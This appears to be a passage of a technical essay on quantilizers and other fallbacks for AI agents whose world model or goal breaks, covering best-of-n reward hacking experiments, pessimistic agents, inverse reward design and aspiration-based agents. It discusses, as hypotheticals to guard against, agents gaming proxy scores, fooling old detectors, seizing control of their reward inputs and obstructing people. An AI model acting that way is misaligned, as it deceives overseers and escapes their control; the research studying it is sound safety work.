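Real predictors can also make the opposite error. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies neural networks that predict an expert's movements as a bell curve with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, σ₀ was small near the demonstrations and collapsed almost to zero away from them, where it should ideally have grown. The usual training method rewards a close fit to the demonstrations but does nothing to keep σ₀ large elsewhere.

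An agent with a KL penalty then has trouble learning. The penalty contains the term (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²), where μ is the agent's mean and μ₀ and σ₀ are the predictor's mean and standard deviation. This term grows a hundredfold when σ₀ shrinks to a tenth, so the penalty pulls the agent towards the predictor's guess in just the situations where the guess is poor. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and the agents then learned much better.

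When the predictor is nearly certain of one action, a quantilizer would avoid the exploding penalties, but it would have no real alternatives to choose from, so at any moderate q it would carry out the predictor's guess, however bad. Near certainty may mean that the predictor knows the person very well or that it has no relevant data, and the probabilities alone don't show which. Rudner and colleagues want a predictor that spreads its probability widely in unfamiliar situations. That would address this problem, but the agent of Cohen and colleagues exploits the same spread.

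### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose separating the predictor's uncertainty about the person from the variation in the person's behaviour. They use an imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. It ranks its hypotheses about the person by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses from the top of the ranking down to that one. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it, as the agent with several translations does. But it doesn't rescale these minimums to add up to one. Instead, it asks a person for help with a probability equal to the shortfall.

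Suppose three hypotheses remain about how a doctor would treat a new condition. They assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to giving a known drug; 0.3, 0.35 and 0.5 to waiting; and 0, 0.05 and 0 to trying an untested procedure. The imitator gives the drug with probability 0.5, waits with probability 0.3, never tries the procedure, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2.

If the true description of the person is among the remaining hypotheses, no action is more likely under the imitator than under the person. A KL limit relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit relative to the person. Similarly, a quantilizer based on the imitator gives no action more than 1/q times the person's probability, which restores the original limit of k/q. If the minimum values add up to less than q, the quantilizer cannot fill its distribution and must ask for help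 with the remaining probability. For example, if q = 0.1 and the minimum values total 0.05, it asks for help half the time.

To be 99 percent sure of keeping the true description, designers must set α below a hundredth of that description's starting weight. If the description is long in the predictor's terms, as it may be after a change of world model, α must be tiny. The imitator then keeps many hypotheses and asks for help often. The requests become rare in the long run, but a fallback matters most at the start. No one knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator either. Cohen and colleagues think that several separately trained models might serve as the hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

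In the forum discussion, a commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. The commenter argued that people can recognize that a system has cured malaria even if no person would have thought of the steps. This limitation is serious for an AI meant to make discoveries, but it matters less for a fallback, which has to keep the AI running until people repair its goal.

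Cohen and colleagues presented the work at a conference on uncertainty in AI in July 2025. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead puts the caution in the reward model, which gives deliberately low estimates when it might be wrong. Language models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, but with the pessimistic reward model they did better without the penalty, even though they moved far from the base policy. Distance from human behaviour is evidently not harmful in itself if the scores are trustworthy, but after a value term has failed, the agent has more reason to distrust the scores than anything else.

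*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the theorem's reasoning to design a safer agent. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a terrible reward of −L. When something simple and unprecedented occurs, the agent cannot rule out that −L will follow, so its expected reward drops. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. The same openness to unprecedented outcomes that the KL-regularized agent could exploit thus makes this agent stop. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), for some constant C, the agent is never the first to bring about E. In the long run, it also performs at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time.

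This agent is not computable either, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. Guarding against more complicated events also raises the proven limit on how often the agent must hand over to a mentor for safety. Each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L that the agent needs, and the limit grows at least in proportion to L. Guarding against events whose descriptions are 20 bits longer therefore multiplies the limit by at least a million.

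## Choosing the quantile when the utility estimates are in doubt

Even with a safe base distribution, someone has to choose the quantile q. Designers would normally do this in advance by estimating how much a smaller q adds to U and how much hidden harm it allows. Both estimates come from the old world model, so the agent may start its fallback with a q that was suitable only under the assumptions it has just discarded.

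### The best quantile in a simple case

Taylor's rule is to pick the q with the highest guaranteed value, which is the average of U over the top q of the base distribution minus k/q. Suppose the values of U run evenly from 0 to 1 under γ. The best tenth of actions then average 0.95, and in general the top q averages 1 − q/2, so the guaranteed value is

G(q) = 1 − q/2 − k/q.

The guarantee is highest at q = √(2k), where it equals 1 − √(2k). If k is 0.005, the best quantile is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.90; if k is 0.02, they are 0.2 and 0.80. At k = 0.5, the best quantile is 1 and the guarantee falls to zero, so the agent should do nothing.

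An agent that keeps q = 0.1 when k is really 0.02 is guaranteed 0.75 instead of 0.80, a small loss. Larger underestimates of k are much worse. At k = 0.095, the guarantee with q = 0.1 falls to zero, while q = 0.44 would guarantee 0.56. At k = 0.5, the guarantee with q = 0.1 is −4.05. Overestimating k does far less harm. If k is really zero, an agent with q = 0.1 gives up only 0.05.

Designers who are unsure should therefore lean towards a larger quantile. The limit on hidden cost is proportional to k, so they can put their average estimate of k into the formula. If they are 90 percent confident that k is 0.005 but see a 10 percent chance that the old estimate was badly wrong and k is 0.5, the average is 0.0545. The best quantile is then 0.33, more than three times what it would be if they were certain that k was 0.005.

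When U has some other distribution, the agent should keep lowering its cutoff as long as the next action scores more than the current guarantee. In the shop example, the agent stops at q = 0.03 because the guarantee there is just under 9 and the next action, opening on Sundays, scores 8. So imitation is best whenever the lowest-scoring action scores no more than k below the average. If scores run evenly from 0.9 to 1, a k of 0.05 is enough to favour imitation.

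*When to use quantilization*, a forum post on these trade-offs, considers the other extreme, maximization. If k is above zero, a maximizer could have the best guarantee only if the average of U over the top q grew faster than 1/q as q shrank, which would require U to have an infinite average under γ. According to the post, quantilization does best when some fairly common actions score much higher than the rest. Designers therefore need to know the shape of U as well as the size of k, and a discovery can change either.

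### Scores that change while their order stays the same

A quantilizer with a fixed q uses only the order of the scores. If a new world model changes every score but not their order, the agent behaves exactly as before, even though the best q may have changed.

Suppose a medical AI learns that the treatments it ranks differ in benefit only a quarter as much as it thought, while their hidden harms are the same. If the scores cover a range of s instead of 1, the best quantile is √(2k/s). With k = 0.005 and s = 0.25, the best quantile rises from 0.1 to 0.2. If the new model instead lowers every score by 0.95, the best quantile is still 0.1, but the guarantee falls from 0.90 to −0.05, so the AI should do nothing.

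De Blanc's translation map also affects the scale of U, because averaging old utilities pulls scores towards the middle, as it did for the middle cell of the corridor. The spread of the translated scores therefore reflects the map's uncertainty as well as real differences between outcomes. A narrower spread raises the best q, so the error at least makes the choice of q more cautious.

### An order that no longer tracks value

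A failed value term can also make the ranking of actions wrong. If the ranking is unrelated to what people want, the guarantee in the simple case is 0.5 − k/q, which is highest at q = 1. If the ranking is reversed, a small quantile selects the worst actions.

An agent will usually be somewhere between these cases. Let ρ be the probability that the ranking is still right minus the probability that it is reversed. The expected value of the top q is then 1/2 + ρ(1 − q)/2, and the best quantile is √(2k/ρ), capped at 1. If ρ is zero or negative, the agent should imitate. The table assumes that k has risen to 0.02, so plain imitation guarantees 0.48 whatever ρ is.

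| ρ | Best q | Guarantee at the best q | Guarantee at the old q of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

The old quantile is worse than imitation when ρ is below 0.4. If k stays at 0.005, doubt about the ranking has a smaller effect, and halving ρ raises the best quantile only from 0.10 to 0.14. But losing a value term tends to raise k as well, as in the delivery example.

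This formula quantifies Armstrong's proposal to raise q towards 1 as the readings of a goal diverge. If two readings are equally plausible and rank actions independently, ranking by either one gives a ρ of 0.5. If they rank actions in opposite orders, ρ is zero. The formula doesn't fully answer Armstrong's complaint that designers have no good guide to how cautious to be, because someone still has to estimate ρ and k in the new model.

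### How hidden cost grows with U

A single number such as ρ also doesn't show where in the ranking the errors are. Suppose a thousand people try to raise a factory's output. Nine hundred use ordinary methods that score 0.3, and 99 use skilled methods that score 0.8. One person uses an extreme method that scores 1 and does hidden damage of 20. The table gives the average score at several quantiles, before and after subtracting hidden damage. The last column recalculates the average after damage for the case where each skilled method is also found to do hidden damage of 1.

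| q | Average U | Net value, only the extreme method harmful | Net value, skilled methods harmful too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.82 | −1.18 | −2.08 |

If only the extreme method is harmful, a quantile of 0.5 includes too many mediocre actions and a quantile of 0.01 gives too much weight to the harmful one. If the skilled methods are harmful too, high scores always come with serious harm, and no quantile below 1 helps. The scores and the base distribution are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from them which case it is in.

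One variant samples from all actions that score within some margin of the highest score, however rare those actions are. It is less likely to choose mediocre actions but more likely to choose only harmful ones. With a margin of 10 percent, the factory agent would use the extreme method every time.

Designers can make q easier to choose by setting a goal that ordinary actions can fully achieve. For example, they might ask an AI to make one paperclip and give it no credit for a second. If they leave it simple tools and some steel, they can be fairly sure that a safe plan exists, because they could carry one out themselves. Many similar plans are probably safe too. If 30 percent of people's attempts earn full marks, the agent can use a quantile of 0.3 without giving up any score. Designers still have to predict which tasks people can do safely, and they can be wrong, but they don't need to know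 k nearly as precisely.

### Estimating the error from past records

*Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from, how designers would estimate the average error, and how they would decide how much risk to accept. According to the paper, a smaller quantile may seem to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. The factory's operators would see this apparent improvement because they can observe only the average score, which keeps rising as q falls. They will also be tempted to keep lowering q, since each small step adds little risk.

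One reply is that designers can measure how reliable U is and calculate q from the result. They set aside some ordinary actions whose true value they know, compare these values with the agent's estimates, and use a standard statistical bound to set an upper limit on the average error. The agent then chooses the distribution over actions that does best in the worst case, considering every utility function consistent with this limit. In a toy model with 40 possible policies, q fell from 0.63 to 0.02 as the information about U improved.

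A limit on the average size of the error always leads to a quantilizer, as in Taylor's derivation. The result can differ if the agent holds a range of possible values for each action and the limit applies to how much the true values would surprise it on average. If a high-scoring action has a very wide range, it could turn out terrible without surprising the agent much. The worst case then includes large losses among the top-ranked actions, and the agent sometimes does best to exclude them.

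Small quantiles require a lot of evidence. Suppose the worst action does 10 units of hidden damage on the scale where U runs evenly from 0 to 1. To justify q = 0.1, designers need to show that k is at most 0.005. They can be 95 percent confident of this if they check 6,000 ordinary actions and find no hidden damage. To justify q = 0.01, they need to show that k is at most 0.00005, which takes 600,000 harmless actions.

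After a world model changes, designers would have to recheck the same records using the new idea of harm. If a value term is empty, they have no true values to compare with the agent's estimates. The statistical bound also provides little information about situations that never occur under γ.

The error can grow because people respond to the agent's method. The discussion under *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that picks a new teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. This works if the pool contains a fixed, limited amount of "counterfeit performance". But if all the teachers start teaching to the test, an earlier estimate of k is no longer valid.

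Knowing the size of the error is also not always enough. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, written by participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp research programme, examines cases in which each score is the true value plus random error. The team calculated an action's expected true value given its score and found that when extreme errors were much more common than extreme true values, a very high score carried almost no information about true value.

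In one of these cases, the size of the error varied from action to action and the true values followed a bell curve. Actions with moderate scores had the highest expected value, while those with extremely high scores had only average expected value. With several sources of error, expected value could rise and fall more than once as the score increased. An agent that knew the exact distributions could choose the action with the highest expected value and would not need to quantilize. But if its beliefs about the errors are wrong, the expected value it calculates becomes another flawed proxy, and selecting for it brings back the original problem. The team suggested milder optimization for this situation but had not finished testing it.

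### Quantiles as bits of selection

A quantile can also be expressed in bits of information. Narrowing the options to the top half takes one bit, and each further halving takes another, so a quantile of q corresponds to log₂(1/q) bits, or about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 bits for q = 0.001. Each extra bit doubles the limit on hidden cost. In the simple case with k = 0.005, moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.05 raises the average of U by 0.025 but raises the limit on hidden cost by 0.05.

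One critic uses this to argue that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer restricted to strategies that can be described in about log₂(1/q) bits. Suppose q is 0.001. A short program can generate a fixed list of strategies that look like random draws from γ. The first few thousand almost certainly include one from the top thousandth, and specifying its position takes about 12 bits, plus a fixed number for the program. The restricted optimizer can therefore score about as well as the quantilizer.

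The converse holds if γ favours strategies with short descriptions. The best strategy with a ten-bit description then has a base probability of about one in a thousand, so a quantilizer with q slightly below that will choose it or something equally good. The critic notes that MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was generally dissatisfied with that approach. The critic thinks quantilizers fail for the same reason.

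This argument compares the two agents' scores but not the harm they do. Suppose people carry out a harmful plan with a ten-bit description once in a billion times. The restricted optimizer may choose it every time, while a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses it at most once in a million times. The converse also does not apply to a γ that reflects human behaviour, because people do not choose plans by the length of their descriptions.

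The critic would be right if the quantilizer's designers rebuilt the base distribution γ from description lengths after the world model changed, because new concepts can give dangerous plans short descriptions. A quantilizer that takes γ from recorded human behaviour does not have this weakness.

### A robot that selects actions with a faulty simulator

Few experiments have tested quantilizers. In Carey's, smaller quantiles raised the proxy reward in Mountain Car and Hopper, but there was no clear trend in Video Pinball. There is more evidence about best-of-n sampling, which has the same limit on hidden cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress that the effectiveness of best-of-n depends critically on the quality of the score used to rank the samples.

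*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the score comes from an inaccurate model of the world. The base policy was π₀.₅, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. At each decision, it proposed up to 75 short movement sequences. A physics simulator predicted the next five control steps for each proposal and scored it on safety and progress, weighted equally. The simulated robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence before the next decision.

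Khattar and colleagues introduced three kinds of error into the simulator that scored the proposals: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, a predicted arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly. They did not change the environment in which the robot acted. They ran each of 60 task cases ten times, with tasks such as placing fruit or handing over a can of soda while avoiding obstacles and human hands.

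They also tried soft selection, which chooses a proposal with probability proportional to e^(β × score), after scaling the scores by their typical spread. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches the usual hard selection of the top score. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, and the share in which it broke at least one. For each kind of error, the table includes the soft setting that Khattar and colleagues singled out. All rows except the first use 75 proposals.

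| Scoring simulator | Selection | Safe completions | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Single proposal | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Accurate | Hard | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions | Hard | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Noisy positions | Soft, β = 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | Hard | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too weak | Soft, β = 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | Hard | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| Arm too strong | Soft, β = 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |

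With an accurate simulator, selection cut violations by more than half. With noisy positions, hard selection among 75 proposals was hardly better than taking the first one. Soft selection beat hard selection under all three errors, but no single setting was best for both measures under every error. An operator who does not know how the model is wrong therefore cannot know which setting to use. Each percentage comes from 600 runs, so chance could explain some of the differences of a few points, especially because the table compares hard selection with the better soft settings.

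In some groups of tasks, more proposals made the results worse. In the hardest tasks involving human hands, with the arm too strong, safe completions fell from 82 to 70 percent as the number of proposals rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Safe completions fell similarly in a larger set of runs, from 77 to 64 percent. With noisy positions, safe completions of the soda task fell from five runs in ten to one in ten as the number of proposals rose from 5 to 75. Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, and other groups showed no steady decline.

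The robot could not solve this by rejecting every proposal that its simulator predicted to be unsafe. Khattar and colleagues applied such a filter to recorded decisions with noisy positions. With 5 proposals, the chosen action broke a rule in 95 decisions where the simulator had predicted no violation. With 75 proposals, this happened in 161 decisions. A wider search finds more actions that are dangerous in ways the model cannot predict. If a fallback's safety check relies on the failed world model, it will miss the same dangers.

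They also tried to correct the balance between safety and progress by fitting new weights to accurate scores. With 75 proposals, this raised safe completions to 86 percent on the hardest hand tasks when the arm was too strong. Across all the held-out tasks, it helped only slightly when the arm was too strong, and it lowered safe completions from 54.2 to 48.8 percent when the arm was too weak. For noisy positions, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and violations rose from 8.5 to 9.2 percent even though the weights were fitted on the same tasks used for the test.

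The experiment separates an error in the world model from a change in the base policy or in the world, which is close to what a theory of q needs. But the goal terms never failed, because "apple", "plate" and "hand" still referred to the right objects and only the predictions about them were wrong. The robot also chose as many as 40 times in a single run, so its overall behaviour could depart from the base policy much further than a single choice among 75 proposals allows.

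### Finding the best number of samples

In experiments with language models, true quality also rises at first and then falls as the number of samples grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes a method that uses answers with both a proxy score and a true score to calculate the number of samples, or the softness of the selection, that gives the highest true reward. In one test, the proxy misjudged only the top 5 percent of 60,000 answers. Well-chosen soft selection earned about 10 percent more true reward than hard selection once there were around 50 samples. When a proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the base policy was the best choice.

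The paper's theorem says that true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, but this needs a further condition. Suppose an answer at rank u, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a true reward of u − u⁵ + 0.3u⁵⁰. The average true reward then rises to 0.39 at two or three samples, falls to 0.22 at about 40, and climbs again towards 0.30. The AI Safety Camp team found this kind of up-and-down relationship with several sources of error. A developer who finds one peak may therefore have missed a better one. More importantly for a fallback, the method requires true scores, which an agent lacks after a value term fails.

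*From Curiosity to Caution* tests a case in which the score becomes unreliable because the questions change. It draws up to 512 answers from a small language model and compares three ways of selecting among them: by a reward model, by how typical an answer looks, and by a combination of the two. A network trained on answers to school mathematics problems measures typicality. On new problems of the same kind, accuracy with the reward model alone peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent with 512 answers, while the combination reached 81.1 percent.

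On BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the reward model's accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3 percent to 1.7 percent with 512 answers. The combination scored 11.0 percent, and typicality alone scored 22.1 percent, so the system did best in this unfamiliar domain when it ignored the reward model. This supports setting the ranking aside when there is strong reason to distrust it. It is weaker evidence for raising q to 1, because the system still chose the most typical of 512 answers instead of drawing one at random, as an imitator would.

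## Other fallbacks: stopping, asking, worst-case choice and revising the old model

A quantilizer takes a base distribution and a utility function from the old world model, and a change of model can damage both. Some other fallbacks need only one of these, and some need neither.

To compare these fallbacks, suppose a care robot is using a hoist to move a woman from her bed to a chair. Its goal is the patient's welfare. While she is in the air, the robot switches to a better world model in which "patient" has two successors, a living body and a person with feelings and wishes. The table gives the robot's options, how often human carers choose each one at this point, and how good each is for the body and for the person.

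| Action | γ | Body | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at full speed | 0.20 | 10 | 2 |
| Finish slowly, talking to her | 0.30 | 7 | 7 |
| Put her back in bed | 0.45 | 3 | 8 |
| Leave her hanging in the sling | 0.05 | −1 | −10 |

### Stopping

Stopping needs neither γ nor U, but designers have to define it. The robot could cut the power to its motors, hold its joints at their present angles, or keep sending the last motor command. If it cuts the power, what happens to the woman in the sling depends on the hoist's brake. Holding leaves her where she is, and repeating the last command lifts her higher. All three definitions still apply after the model changes, because motor commands keep their meaning. But the designers had to judge beforehand, using the old model, which was safe.

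No definition of stopping is safe in every state. Switching off is harmless while the woman is in bed, but it may be the worst thing the robot can do while she is in the air. Taylor's rule for not acting assumes that doing nothing is worth zero, but here it is worth −1 to the body and −10 to the person.

A commenter on *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a 2020 forum post, suggests a more flexible version. The system reverts to a safe baseline policy whenever its situation is not on a list of acceptable ones, which people extend over time. For the hoist, the baseline could be to lower the load onto the nearest support. But if the list uses the old model's terms, "patient in sling, hoist working normally" still matches the robot's situation after the concept "patient" has split, so the robot never switches to the baseline.

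### Asking people

The robot could instead call a nurse. If it asks which of the two successors it should serve, the nurse has to solve the problem the robot couldn't, and may still think in terms of the old model. But if it asks what to do now, the nurse can take the controls and put the woman back in bed, which gives the robot an example of human behavior in the new situation, with no old records to translate.

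It is also safer for the mentor to take the controls than to approve the robot's plans. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor may fail to recognize that a series of actions leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor ever to take by accident.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives a formal model of when an agent should ask a mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.99 percent safe at each step has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 10,000 steps. The aim is for the gap between the agent's and the mentor's performance over the whole period to shrink towards zero as the period gets longer, while the agent asks less and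 less often.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent acts as usual when its state is close to one where it asked a relevant question before, and otherwise asks a mentor for help. Closeness depends on the features the agent uses to compare states. Under the old features, a woman in a sling looks like hundreds of earlier cases, so a robot that kept those features would not ask about her. The agent's success is also measured against the mentor's own record, and a mentor from before germ theory would have taught a surgical robot to operate with dirty instruments.

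Answers take time as well, and the woman is still in the air. A robot that asks needs some other rule for the wait.

### The worst case over readings of the goal

If no nurse is available, the robot could choose the action whose lowest score across the readings is highest. It would then finish slowly, since that scores at least 7 on both readings and every other action scores 3 or less on at least one. This rule requires a list of readings but not γ.

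Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe a way to produce the list. They treat the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, not as a definition of it. The designer chose it because it led to good behavior in the training environment, so any other reward that favors the same behavior there is about as likely to be the true one. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, one version of the calculation is

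P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(η w·f̃) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, and w is a candidate for the true weights. f̃ is the vector of average features of the behavior that w̃ produces in training, η is the degree of confidence in the designer, and Z(w) corrects for candidates that would reward almost any behavior.

Their test was a grid world in which a robot had to reach a target, preferably over dirt rather than grass. The training maps had no lava and the designer's reward ignored it, but lava covered 5 percent of the test maps. A robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava. Under the calculation, rewards with a heavy penalty for lava fitted the training maps equally well, so a robot that planned for the worst case went around it.

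A harder version resembles an ontological crisis more closely, because the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each square. When the reward was a function of these measurements, the method worked about as well as before. When a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, all the robots did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, and the cautious robot did worse because it had to infer the possible rewards from squares that were already labelled. De Blanc's translation map similarly assigns every new state to old ones. To find out which readings of its reward are possible, a robot should therefore work from the new model's description, before any translation.

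Worst-case choice also needs a reference point, which maximizing an average does not. Adding a constant to every score on one reading doesn't change how that reading ranks the options, but it can change which reading is the worst. With the scores in the table, the care robot finishes slowly. If it instead measures improvement over leaving the woman in the sling, it finishes at full speed, which gains 11 for the body and 12 for the person. If it measures improvement over having her in bed, both ways of finishing are worse for the person, so it puts her back.

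Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered using the robot's initial state as the reference, which makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure about the reward. In their preliminary tests, the average features of the training behavior worked best as the reference. Using them means relying again on a record of past behavior described in old features, though a less detailed one than a base distribution.

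The method cannot protect anything missing from the list of possible readings. If the care robot considers only the reading of "patient" as the body, it finishes at full speed. If "patient" had turned out to refer to nothing, there would be no readings to compare. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that a robot planning for the worst case avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, along with bad ones.

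### The worst case over world models

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent applies the same idea to world models. It assigns a probability to each model in a very large set and keeps just enough of the most probable ones for their total probability to exceed β. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

The agent can also hand control to a mentor. At each step it samples one world model and one hypothesis about the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor acts if this reward exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

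The safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, for example "the robot drops someone". Imagine a world model that matches the true one until E occurs and then gives zero reward forever, and let w_E be the probability the agent gave this model at the start. The chance that the agent is never the first to bring about E is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w_E.

The proof works because no data can separate the disaster model from the true one before E happens, so the disaster model stays among those the agent considers if β is high enough. Any action that would immediately cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or calls the mentor. The designers don't have to define E, but they need a limit on how hard it is to compute whether E has happened. The true world model must also be in the set of models.

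If w_E is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. In the forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting and is less likely to outperform people. He is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to justify confidence in its safety. Nobody knows how to compute such an agent for realistic sets of models. One commenter described it as a conservative that would not take extreme action even in extreme circumstances. If the building caught fire and nobody had ever cut a sling to free someone, the agent would probably leave the cutting to the mentor.

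β also works differently from q. A quantilizer at q = 1 imitates people exactly, but raising β towards 1 does not turn the pessimistic agent into an imitator. Cohen and Hutter prove this with a mentor who tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth one half. Whatever the value of β, the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time. This is an improvement here, but it means that β gives no limit like k/q on how far common but slightly harmful actions can increase.

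The pessimistic agent passes both tests, because its mentor acts in person and its goal is a reward signal that people supply. It contains no value term that could fail, although one may fail in the minds of the people giving the rewards. De Blanc rejected goals of this kind because an agent may seize control of its own inputs. Cohen and Hutter give an informal answer, which they do not claim settles the matter. An agent might be unsure whether its reward depends on satisfying its operators or on which keys someone presses on a keyboard. If it plans for the worse of the two, seizing the keyboard looks bad, because that would not satisfy the operators.

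### Aiming for a range

Another way to avoid extremes is to give the agent a target it can reach without maximizing anything. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, describe an agent with several metrics and a set of acceptable average totals for them, called its aspiration. A shopping agent's aspiration might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

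At each step the agent works out which totals it can still reach and passes a smaller target to the next step. With a single metric, it may pick any action and then balance it with a second one. If the first action leads to an average of 8, the second leads to 2 and the target is 6, the agent takes the first action with probability 2/3.

This suits a split term well. The care robot can replace its single welfare metric with one for the body and one for the person, and aim for an average of 5 to 8 on each. Finishing slowly meets this target, but so does a policy that finishes slowly nine times in ten and leaves the woman in the sling the tenth time, since its averages are 6.2 and 5.3. The guarantee covers only averages, so Dima and colleagues suggest further criteria for choosing among the policies that meet the target, such as low variance.

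One of these criteria, the "disordering potential" of a state, is relevant to stopping. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from that state, whether through an internal failure or on purpose. A robot that avoids states with high disordering potential should be less dangerous if something goes wrong. However, the potential is defined as the highest entropy of the future that any policy could produce, and entropy depends on how finely the model describes outcomes. If a new model splits every outcome into two equally likely ones, the potential rises at every step even though the robot's surroundings are the same.

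The design needs no base distribution, though Dima and colleagues suggest staying close to a default policy, perhaps learned from people, if one is available. It does need metrics, and designers need some idea of what the metrics mean to choose the target range. The algorithm also requires a target that the agent can reach, so if the target becomes unreachable when the agent changes its world model, that is a clear sign that the goal needs attention.

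### Quantilization as worst-case choice

The quantilizer also belongs to the worst-case family. As explained earlier, it is the best response to every utility function V whose average distance from U under γ is at most k. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* extends this result to other measures of distance. If designers assume that

(E_γ |U − V|ᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ k,

the best distribution over actions is

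Q(a) ∝ γ(a) · max(U(a) − b, 0)^(p−1),

for some cutoff b. At p = 1, every action above the cutoff becomes more likely by the same factor, as in a quantilizer. At p = 2, an action that clears the cutoff by three times as much gets three times the boost. As p goes to infinity, the agent becomes a maximizer over the actions that γ allows. How hard it is safe to optimize thus depends on how designers think the errors in U behave, and every member of the family needs both γ and U.

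The framework also allows designers to combine several sets of utility functions. Applied to the care robot, this means guarding against errors around each of the two readings. The robot then chooses Q to maximize

min(E_Q[U_body], E_Q[U_person]) − k · maxₐ Q(a)/γ(a).

The robot follows its readings when they are trustworthy and otherwise stays close to what people do. With k = 0.1, it always finishes slowly. With k = 1, it finishes slowly 37 percent of the time, finishes at full speed 24 percent of the time and puts the woman back in bed 39 percent of the time, but never leaves her in the sling. No action is then more than 1.22 times as likely as it is among carers.

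*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* gives a related result for translating a worst-case goal from one space of outcomes to another, even when the map between them is uncertain. The paper does not apply this to changes of world model, but de Blanc's φ could serve as the map. Suppose the robot knows only that φ should give the body between 30 and 70 percent of the weight. If each option is scored at its least favorable weight, finishing slowly scores 7, putting her back scores 4.5 and finishing at full speed scores 4.4.

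A comment under the post warns that an agent that assigns low worst-case values to unfamiliar states of the world has a reason to stop people from bringing those states about. For example, the care robot might prevent the woman's family from taking her home. Applying the caution to the agent's own policies instead largely avoids this problem.

### Keeping the goal in the original model

Some proposals try to salvage the damaged inputs instead of doing without them. The simplest lets the agent predict with any model but assign value using only the concepts it started with. People may do something similar, which might explain some of their confusion about morality.

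The agent then needs a link from its new predictions to the old concepts. It could calculate the link, which is de Blanc's translation map again, or it could keep its old detectors. With the old detectors, the care robot would predict what its cameras and pulse sensor will record and use the old software to classify the patient as well or unwell. This would always produce an answer, even if the concept "patient" referred to nothing.

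The robot's predictions could improve while its detectors stay the same. This is dangerous because a robot with a better model of light and cameras can find actions that make the old software report that the woman is healthy, whatever her condition. A quantilizer would limit how often the robot took such actions, provided that the change had left γ intact.

### Quantilizing the standard of value

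If nobody trusts the base distribution, a system could search for a better one. This search can go wrong in the same way as a search for actions, so the alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested in 2018 quantilizing this search too. That requires a base distribution over base distributions, then another over those, and so on. Demski hoped that a system could learn one general idea of an unsuspicious way to proceed and use it at every level.

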